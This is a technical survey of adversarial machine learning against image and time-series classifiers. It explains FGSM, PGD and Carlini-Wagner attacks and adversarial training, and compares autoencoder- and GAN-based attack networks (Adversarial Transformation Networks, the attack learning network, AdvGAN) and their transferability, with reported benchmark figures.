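# Autoencoders trained to attack or defend classifiers

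## What are adversarial examples, and what is an autoencoder?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change, often too faint to see, that makes an accurate classifier name the wrong class. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input into a set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into an output of the same shape as the input, usually a copy of it. Researchers have trained some autoencoders to produce adversarial changes and others to remove them before the classifier receives the image. Both uses belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can make trained models fail and how to prevent it.

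### Classifiers and small changes

For each input x, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a targeted adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to x but that the classifier assigns to a wrong class t chosen by the attacker. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.

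The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and "close" means that δ is small by some measure. The L2 size, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity size, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. Neither exactly matches how different two images look to a person, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but both are easy to compute.

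A grey image has four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white: x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.80). A toy classifier computes the logit for "cat" as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − x₄ and keeps the logit for "dog" at 0. The cat logit is 0.2, which softmax converts to a 55% probability of cat. Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.03 and brightening the other two by 0.03 lowers the cat logit to −0.1 and the probability to 47.5%, so the classifier now answers "dog". This perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 0.06.

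Real images are easier to attack because they have far more pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why for a linear classifier like the toy one. If the classifier has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

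Most of the relevant figures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Perturbations are usually limited to an L-infinity size of 8/255, so each number can change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. A perturbation that changes every number by the maximum has an L2 size of about 1.74.

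### Three standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, can also give the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

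x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The change to the four-pixel image was such a step. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This ε is large, but the digits stay legible.

One big step works well only if the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each. After every step it projects the result back into the permitted region, which for an L-infinity limit just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value:

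xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point inside the region and compared FGSM with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. At 8/255, the network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients will do much better than PGD. PGD has been the default test ever since.

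The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from a different problem. FGSM and PGD do as much damage as they can within a fixed limit, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces the wrong class at all. Their L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of the target class t, and is zero once t has won. The constant c sets the balance between staying small and succeeding, and the attack finds it by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value tried. It is slow but precise. For the four-pixel image it would find a change of length about 0.037, where FGSM used 0.06.

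Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test a defence called defensive distillation, in which a second network trains on the first network's softened output probabilities. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack and perturbation limit. It means little unless the attacker's knowledge is also specified. The target classifier is the trained classifier being attacked or protected, and we assume that its owner has put a cleaning model in front of it.

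In an oblivious attack, the attacker doesn't know about the cleaning model and computes the perturbation on the classifier alone. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights, and computes the perturbation on the defended system, which is the cleaning model and the classifier treated as one function. If there is no cleaning model, a white-box attack is one in which the attacker has full access to the classifier.

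A black-box attacker doesn't have the network's weights, but can send queries and observe the answers, or compute a perturbation on another model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. Mądry and colleagues measured how much access to the weights matters, using seven-step PGD against the same hardened CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With white-box access, the attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations from a separately trained copy of the hardened network reduced it to 64.2%. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network look nearly immune.

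### Autoencoders and their variants

A basic autoencoder learns to copy its input. The encoder maps the input x to a code z, and the decoder maps z to an output x̂. Training adjusts both, without labels, to make the reconstruction error ‖x̂ − x‖₂² small over many examples.

Copying would be trivial if the code were as large as the input, so designers usually make it much smaller, which creates a bottleneck in the middle of the network. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a code of, say, 32 numbers cannot record each of them separately. The network has to use those numbers for whatever varies most among digits, such as slant, thickness and the shape of the strokes. The output is a little blurred, and patterns that were rare in the training images tend to disappear, which is why researchers hope an autoencoder might remove an adversarial perturbation.

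A denoising autoencoder is trained on corrupted images, typically ones with random noise added, and the loss compares its output with the clean original. Copying the input would reproduce the corruption, so the network must learn what clean images look like, even if its code is wide.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from each distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that grows as these distributions depart from a standard normal one. As a result, neighbouring codes decode to similar images, and decoding a randomly drawn code produces a new image. The images are usually blurrier than those from an ordinary autoencoder.

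Blur is a problem when the output should match the input in almost every detail. The U-Net, first designed to outline structures in biomedical images, addresses this with skip connections. Its encoder lowers the resolution in stages and its decoder raises it again. At each resolution, a skip connection passes the encoder's intermediate results directly to the decoder, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the low-resolution middle of the network. A U-Net trained only to copy its input would learn nothing of interest. It is not an autoencoder in the compressing sense, though the literature often calls it one. It suits tasks that should change only a little of the image.

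An autoencoder can learn to add a perturbation or remove one, depending on the loss used to train it. A loss that rewards the target classifier's mistakes produces an attack network, which turns clean inputs into adversarial examples in one pass. Training the same architecture to recover the clean image produces a cleaning autoencoder.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or one from G and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between a step that improves D's guesses and a step that changes G to make them worse. G minimises and D maximises E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where the first E is an average over real images x and the second is an average over random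 vectors z. In the ideal outcome, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D can do no better than output one half for every image. In practice, training can easily become unstable, and G may produce only a few kinds of image that fool D. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the networks, and a GAN's output need not be an adversarial example.

### Adversarial training and the current record

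The most successful defence of a classifier has a similar two-sided form, except that a fresh search for each image takes the place of the second network. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the worst perturbation within the limit for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In this procedure, called adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. The important part is that PGD runs against the updated classifier for each new batch.

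Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that took less computation, with FGSM examples making up half of the training loss. On MNIST, this cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD. They also found that the classifier must be large, because small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class.

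Compute has been the main burden since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. They trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. It ranks first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives it the same rank.

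RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), these are FAB, Square Attack and two self-adjusting versions of PGD. FAB looks for small changes that cross the classifier's decision boundary, and Square Attack needs only queries to the classifier. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report an AutoAttack score slightly higher than the leaderboard's best. They adversarially trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but RobustBench does not list it.

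| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy in this category. That is the score under AutoAttack alone for MeanSparse, a model that adds a processing step to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. When evaluators adapted the attack to the added step, RobustBench lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's score without that step. The best current robust accuracy is therefore about 74 or 75%, and a defence that reports much more at this limit was probably tested with a weak attack.

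Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

A ceiling of 100% is also unrealistic. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, based on how it grew with model size, data and compute. In a small trial, people also classified only about 90% of the AutoAttack images correctly, because some perturbations had changed what the picture appeared to show, even within the 8/255 limit.

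## How does an autoencoder learn to attack a classifier?

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack run a new optimization for every image. An attack network is instead trained on many images, with its weights adjusted until its outputs fool the classifier. The trained network then turns a new image into an adversarial example in one forward pass.

A per-image attack searches for the δ that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y) of the classifier f on one particular x. The trainer of an attack network G with weights θ solves a different problem:

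maximise over θ: E[ L(f(x + G_θ(x)), y) ]

where E is the average over the training images. One set of weights has to serve every image, so under the same perturbation limit the network can't do better on average than a perfect search on each image would. Real searches aren't perfect, which leaves a trained network some room to win.

The target classifier's weights stay fixed during training. Gradients still pass back through the classifier to the pixels, as in FGSM, and then to the attack network's weights. Training the attack network therefore requires full access to the classifier, but using the trained network doesn't.

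### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks of this kind at Google. Each network aims at one target class t, chosen in advance. A training step goes like this:

1. Run an image x through the classifier and record its probabilities, y.
2. Edit y into r(y, t), a similar list in which class t comes first.
3. Run x through the attack network to get x′, then run x′ through the classifier to get new probabilities y′.
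4. Update the attack network to reduce β · L₂(x, x′) + L₂(y′, r(y, t)).

The image term, with weight β, keeps x′ close to x. The output term pulls the classifier's output towards the edited list. Without it, the network would learn to copy its input. Training does not use the correct labels, so an attacker can train on unlabelled images.

The edit in step 2 is the reranking function. It replaces the probability of class t with α times the largest probability in y, leaves the others unchanged, and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target class t is the third, and α is 1.5, the value that Baluja and Fischer used. The third entry becomes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Dividing by the new total, 1.95, gives 0.359, 0.103 and 0.538.

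The reranked target puts the first class second and the second class third. With a target of 0, 0 and 1, the network would have to erase every trace of the first class, which means changing a lot of pixels because the original image looks like that class. The reranked target is also much closer to the classifier's original probabilities, at an L2 distance of 0.56, compared with 1.16 for the other.

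Baluja and Fischer tried three architectures against an MNIST classifier that was 98.6% accurate, training ten networks per architecture, one for each target digit. They counted an attack as successful when the classifier output the target digit, and excluded images that the classifier had already assigned to that digit. The fully connected architecture succeeded on 69.1% of images with β at 0.010, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001. Over the same range, the success rates of the two convolutional architectures rose from 61.8% to 89.2% and from 66.6% to 91.4%.

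Lowering β produces more successful attacks, but the digits look less like the originals. At β = 0.005, one of the convolutional networks mostly darkens patches of light strokes and leaves the empty background empty, without the speckled noise of many gradient attacks. A higher β can prevent some changes altogether. At 0.010, Baluja and Fischer could not find any 0 that the network had successfully turned into a 1. The loss does not cap the size of the perturbation, so a success rate for one of these networks means little without its β.

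The reranking mostly worked as intended. When an attack succeeded, the classifier ranked the original digit second in at least 91.7% of cases for every architecture and value of β.

Baluja and Fischer ran 1,000 test digits through all ten networks of one convolutional design, which had an average success rate of 82.5%. All ten networks succeeded on 283 of the digits. If failures were random, that number would have been below 200, which suggests that the failures cluster on particular digits. When Baluja and Fischer chained the ten networks, so that each one worked on the output of the previous one, 741 digits fooled the classifier at every stage, but most were too faded to recognise by the ninth.

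### Adding a perturbation or rebuilding the image

An Adversarial Transformation Network can take two forms. In the perturbation form, the network computes a perturbation G(x), adds it to the input image x, and passes the sum through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Small starting weights make small perturbations easy to learn. In the autoencoding form, the network rebuilds the whole image from its code and introduces the adversarial change as it does so.

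Baluja and Fischer compared the two on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked Inception ResNet v2, then among the best classifiers available, and tested each attack network on 1,000 validation images. The table shows the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Form and architecture | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
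|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding, encoder from the classifier's own first layers | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Autoencoding, convolutions with resizing | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Autoencoding, convolutions and deconvolutions | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Perturbation, encoder from the classifier's own first layers | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation, large fully connected layers | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

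The architecture that reuses the classifier's first layers was tested as both an autoencoder and a perturbation network, and it did better as an autoencoder on all four classes. Both perturbation networks failed almost completely on the volcano class, which is odd because Baluja and Fischer had tuned their training settings on that class alone.

The perturbation networks also ignored most of their input. They added nearly the same pattern, in the same place, to every image, usually along the edges or in the corners. One that targeted the class "soccer ball" added a faint piece of a football to each image. For a linear classifier, such as the four-pixel example in the previous section, the gradient is the same at every input, so the same perturbation is best for all images and an attack network doesn't need to use x. Deep networks are close enough to linear for constant patterns to work well.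 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single perturbations that changed the predictions of ImageNet classifiers on up to 93.7% of images. An attacker whose network produces a constant pattern could store the pattern and use it without the network.

The autoencoding networks adapted their changes to each image. On a photograph of a dog, one of them left the sky almost unchanged and added a few orange dots to the face, and the classifier labeled the result "volcano". On a picture of a space shuttle, it darkened the lines on the tarmac until they resembled stripes, and the label was "zebra". The networks' weakness was blur, which autoencoders usually produce. Downsampling loses the exact position of edges, and the L2 term penalizes a sharp edge in the wrong place more than a soft one, so the networks smoothed edges out. Baluja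 and Fischer noticed that these errors help the attack, because where the image has fine detail the reconstruction is already wrong, and an adversarial pattern placed there adds little to the loss. The networks concentrated their changes in those regions.

A generator with skip connections should avoid much of the blur. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) mentions that by 2018 Poursaeed and colleagues had built attack generators from U-Nets, which have such connections.

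### The attack learning network

In the same year, Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, arrived at much the same idea independently. Their attack learning network is a convolutional autoencoder with fourteen hidden layers. (The paper also trains a second autoencoder to undo attacks, which belongs with the cleaning defences.) The attack minimises

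α · ‖x − x′‖₂ − ‖e_y − p(x′)‖₁

where p(x′) is the classifier's list of probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The α here is a weight on image similarity and has nothing to do with the α in the reranking function.

The L1 term equals 2(1 − q), where q is the probability the classifier gives the true class. The true-class entry differs from e_y by 1 − q, and the other probabilities add up to another 1 − q. The network therefore learns to drive q towards zero, and it makes no difference which wrong classes receive the remaining probability.

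Nguyen and colleagues trained their autoencoder on true labels, unlike an Adversarial Transformation Network. Using the classifier's own predictions instead would have let an attacker train on unlabelled images, but they considered the version with labels more powerful. The choice matters when the classifier is often wrong, and theirs misclassified about 15% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On an image that the classifier already misclassifies, a loss based on its own prediction would push it away from the wrong answer and possibly back to the right one.

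To aim at a particular class, they replaced the true label in the loss with the target label and flipped the sign, so that training moves the classifier's output toward the target. Their targeted attack then makes one candidate for every wrong class and keeps the one that changes the image least. With ten classes, it needs nine candidates per image, so the attack no longer takes a single pass.

| Attack | Accuracy left, MNIST | Reported distortion, MNIST | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Reported distortion, CIFAR-10 |
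|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.45% | – | 84.59% | – |
| FGSM | 0.72% | 14.99 | 4.21% | 10.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03% | 1.51 | 0% | 0.18 |
| Attack learning network, untargeted | 1.65% | 4.43 | 6.16% | 2.57 |
| Attack learning network, targeted | 0.0% | 4.34 | 8.21% | 3.01 |

Another attack network from the period was about as damaging. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Hayes and Danezis's network cut classifier accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

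The table's accuracy figures alone give little reason to train a network. FGSM needs no training and lowered the classifier's accuracy more than the untargeted network did on both datasets. Carlini-Wagner lowered it further, though the targeted network beat Carlini-Wagner on MNIST by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in ten thousand. The reason to train a network is that it seems to distort images much less than FGSM does, but this comparison depends on the distortion columns.

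The FGSM figures in those columns can't be right. Nguyen and colleagues define distortion as the average L2 distance between the original and the changed image. They scale pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 and give FGSM a step of 0.03 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a step of 0.03 can move it by at most 0.03 × √784 = 0.84, yet the table lists 14.99. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit is 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55, yet the table lists 10.03. Both figures are roughly 18 times the possible maximum.

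It is unclear where the error lies. The steps may be misprinted, since 0.03 looks too small for the damage on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 to reach an error of 89.4%. But a distance of 14.99 would need a typical change of 0.54 per pixel, more than half of the full range, which would leave few digits recognizable. A later table in the paper gives 4.55 for what looks like the same attack on the same classifier. The Carlini-Wagner figure for CIFAR-10 is at least plausible. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) gives an average L2 distance of 0.43 for that attack, with random target classes, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

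Comparisons based on these columns are therefore unreliable, including the claim that the network distorts images less than FGSM. If the stated FGSM steps and the network's distances were both correct, the network would distort images more, moving a digit by 4.43 while FGSM moved it by no more than 0.84. Nguyen and colleagues also print sample images in which the FGSM versions look worse, but doubt about the step size makes that comparison uncertain too.

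### AdvGAN

An L2 penalty is a crude stand-in for "looks unchanged". AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a second judge. Its generator is an encoder-decoder that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The changed image x + G(x) then goes both to the frozen target classifier and to a discriminator D, which tries to tell changed images from real ones. The generator's loss has three parts:

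L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is the attack. It borrows the function f of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so it stops pushing once the target class is ahead.

L_GAN is the ordinary GAN loss, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))], with perturbed photographs in place of images made from random numbers. (In their experiments Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version, which trains more stably.)

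L_hinge is E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)] and controls the size of the perturbation G(x). With c set to 1, a perturbation of length 0.8 adds nothing to the loss and one of length 1.3 adds 0.3. An ordinary L2 penalty pushes perturbations towards zero however small they already are, whereas the hinge doesn't penalize lengths up to c.

AdvGAN trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The target classifier never changes, so the attack is one-sided despite AdvGAN's name. The attacker can discard the discriminator after training.

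Xiao and colleagues made three MNIST classifiers give the target class on 97.1% to 98.3% of images, using perturbations with an L-infinity size of at most 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they succeeded on 94.7% of images for a ResNet and 99.3% for a Wide ResNet, a version with more channels in each layer.

To see how much each part of the loss contributes, Xiao and colleagues retrained the generator on MNIST under the same limit. With L_adv and a plain L2 penalty, it succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The first gain makes sense because the hinge doesn't penalize perturbations within the allowance. The second is puzzling because the discriminator also pushes the generator to make realistic images, which one would expect to lower the success rate. Perhaps it steers training away from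 poor solutions, but a single comparison on MNIST isn't enough to tell. The 86.2% also isn't a fair score for Baluja and Fischer's method. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss behind that figure as similar to Baluja and Fischer's, but it has no reranking.

The evidence that the discriminator makes the changed images look realistic is limited. Xiao and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet-style photographs with an L-infinity limit of 0.01 and succeeded on all of them. They showed 50 online workers pairs of original and changed images for two seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the changed image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, a change of at most 0.01 per pixel is hard to see whatever method produces it. The study included no images from PGD or from a generator trained without the discriminator, so it doesn't show whether the discriminator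 helped.

*AdvGAN++* (2019) gives its generator the hidden features of an image as a starting point and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN. Baluja and Fischer had earlier fed the classifier's hidden activations to their MNIST networks as an extra input. Their success rates changed by between −3 and +6 percentage points, with no clear pattern.

### One pass against a fresh search

Speed is the clearest advantage of a learned attack. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for attacks that optimise each image, such as Carlini-Wagner. Bai and colleagues repeat these figures and add 0.7 seconds for PGD. The gap is dramatic only against the slowest kind of attack, since PGD is much stronger than FGSM and still needs less than a thousandth of a second per image.

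None of these times includes training. Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet network for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, which required 128,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. An attacker could run ten-step PGD on 12,800 images with about the same computation. An attack network is therefore worth training only when the attacker has many thousands of images to attack, or will lose access to the classifier's weights before the images arrive.

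The amount of training also grows with the number of target classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that each Adversarial Transformation Network produces only one wrong answer, so an attacker who wanted to be able to target any ImageNet class would need a thousand networks. Bai and colleagues avoid this with a generator that receives the target class as a second input. They also train the discriminator to classify images correctly under attack, using examples from a separate per-image attack, which makes it harder for the generator to fool. One such generator reached an average success rate of about 95% over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 87.76% over the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection.

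The attacking network is usually less precise than an attack that optimizes each image separately. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the untargeted network changed images about three times as much as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and fourteen times as much on CIFAR-10. These ratios deserve little trust because they come from the doubtful columns, but the direction is expected, since Carlini-Wagner spends thousands of steps shrinking the change to one image and a network trained to do well on average cannot. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) also describes Adversarial Transformation Networks as less effective than Carlini-Wagner.

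Part of the extra size may come from the decoder itself. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) runs a new search for each image, as Carlini-Wagner does, but changes features inside a decoder instead of pixels. On MNIST, its targeted attacks needed an average L2 change of 16.78, against 10.07 for Carlini-Wagner. Generating the perturbation in a single pass can't explain this difference, because both methods search image by image. A decoder can produce only certain kinds of change, and these often don't include the smallest adversarial perturbation. Some researchers accept larger changes and drop the pixel limit altogether, as Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) did in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, but their success rates then can't be compared with those of PGD.

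Learned attacks do better when the perturbation size is capped and only the success rate matters. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against a public MNIST classifier that Mądry's group had hardened with adversarial training. AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for Carlini-Wagner and 93.66% for PGD. PGD gets stronger with more steps and restarts, so AdvGAN beat only one configuration of it. Even so, a trained generator can find perturbations that a short search misses.

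The most direct recent comparison uses time series instead of images. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on three types of classifier, using three small public datasets with two classes each. During training, its generator outputs ε · tanh(G(x)), which keeps every change within the limit ε. At attack time, the sign function replaces tanh, so every point in the series moves by exactly ε. The paper compares how often this attack, FGSM and ten-step iterated FGSM (PGD without the random start) change the classifier's prediction.

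The one-pass generator trailed iterated FGSM in six of the nine cases and led in three. Averaged over all nine, FGSM changed 48% of predictions with a single gradient step, the generator changed 71%, and iterated FGSM changed 80% with ten steps. The comparison slightly favors the generator, because its figures are the best from several architectures. Some of the gaps are also tiny. In one of its three wins, the generator scored 97.3% against 96.9%, a difference of one or two series in a test set of 370.

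The gradient attacks did worst against an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on one of the datasets. Iterated FGSM changed only 11.3% of its predictions, fewer than the 36.1% that plain FGSM changed. Evidently, the gradient at each series didn't reliably indicate which perturbation would change the prediction. The one-pass generator changed 18.5%, and a version that Baronov and colleagues trained to apply its perturbation in several small steps changed 67.4%. The multi-step version wasn't better in every case, though, and averaged only 74% over the nine cases.

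Baluja and Fischer also claim that learned attacks have the advantage of variety. Gradient attacks tend to produce similar-looking noise, while Baluja and Fischer's autoencoding networks produced dots, stripes and smears that a detector trained on that noise might miss. They hoped this variety would also make the examples more useful for adversarial training. But they show the variety only in pictures and don't measure it, and most of it is between networks with different architectures or target classes. A single trained network always gives the same output for the same image, whereas PGD can produce a new perturbation from each random start.

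## Do learned perturbations fool classifiers they were not trained on?

An attacker without the target's weights can train an attack network against another classifier, the source, and hope that its perturbations also fool the target. Early results were poor. Baluja and Fischer's attack networks made the source, an MNIST classifier, output the chosen digit 82.5% of the time, but their success rates on four other MNIST classifiers were 7.7%, 15.7%, 16.1% and 28.9%. The classifier with the 15.7% rate had the same architecture as the source but different random starting weights, so the networks had evidently learned to exploit details of the source's particular weights. The test was strict because an attack that produced a wrong answer other than the chosen digit counted as a failure.

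Baluja and Fischer then trained attack networks against three of the five classifiers at once, with an output loss for each. These networks fooled the three classifiers on 82.7% to 93.6% of images. They fooled the other two on 34.7% and 64.1%, up from 15.7% and 28.9%. A change that has to work on three classifiers can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Larger perturbations don't seem to explain the gain, because a higher β, which keeps the output closer to the original image, gave slightly better transfer (37.9% and 70.2%).

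### One perturbation for every image

A perturbation can be universal without transferring to other classifiers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* defines a universal perturbation as one that is likely to fool a given classifier on any image.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained ImageNet generators for both universal and per-image perturbations. For universal perturbations, the generator turned one fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which they scaled to the permitted size and added to every training image. For per-image perturbations, the generator received the photograph instead. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes a similar universal generator that limits the perturbation with a penalty in the loss. According to *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial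 Attacks* (2020), Mopuri and colleagues drew new random patterns and rewarded diversity, so that one network produced many universal perturbations.

Poursaeed and colleagues measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. With an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, their universal perturbation fooled the classifier VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, and their per-image generator fooled it on 80.8%. The per-image generator could have matched the universal perturbation by producing it for every image, so its training had not found the best solution available. The per-image generator did better against another classifier, Inception-v3 (98.3% compared with 82.7%), and its advantage was larger when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class. Over ten randomly chosen target classes, it succeeded on 89.1% of images, compared with 52.0% for the universal perturbations.

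The two kinds overlap in practice. *NAT* (2025) notes that generators often produce the same pattern whatever the input, as Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks did.

The next table shows how well the universal perturbations transferred. Each had an L2 norm of 2,000, or about 5 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph.

| Source | Fooling rate on VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-152 |
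|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers, and perturbations transfer well between them. Perturbations transfer much less well from the VGG networks to ResNet-152, and even less well in the other direction. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that training on two classifiers improves transfer, but the gain on ResNet-152 was only 1.9 points over training on VGG-16 alone. A second classifier that closely resembles the first probably adds little.

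### What improved transfer

Several later generators attack a classifier's intermediate features instead of its final output. Different image classifiers tend to detect similar textures and shapes in their middle layers, so a perturbation that disrupts these features should harm more than one classifier. A generator called LTP learns to maximise the distance between the source classifier's feature maps for the clean and changed images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, and LTP had the highest average success rate, 75.1%. The generators differ in more than their losses, however, so LTP's loss may not be the only reason it did best.

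A direct comparison of losses gave the opposite result. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe two attack networks that took second and third place in the untargeted part of an attack competition. In a separate test with Inception-v3 as the only source classifier and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the network trained with a feature loss fooled seven unseen classifiers on 55% of images on average, compared with 90% for the network trained with a loss on the predicted probabilities. The feature loss used features from just before the final pooling layer, which may be too late in the network for different classifiers to have much in common. The prediction loss keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the source classifier has misclassified the image, which plausibly helps against classifiers with different decision boundaries.

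*NAT* narrows the feature loss to one neuron per generator and reports a 4% improvement in transfer across image domains. It reports an improvement of more than 20% when an attacker trains several such generators and tries them in turn, using fewer than ten queries to the target.

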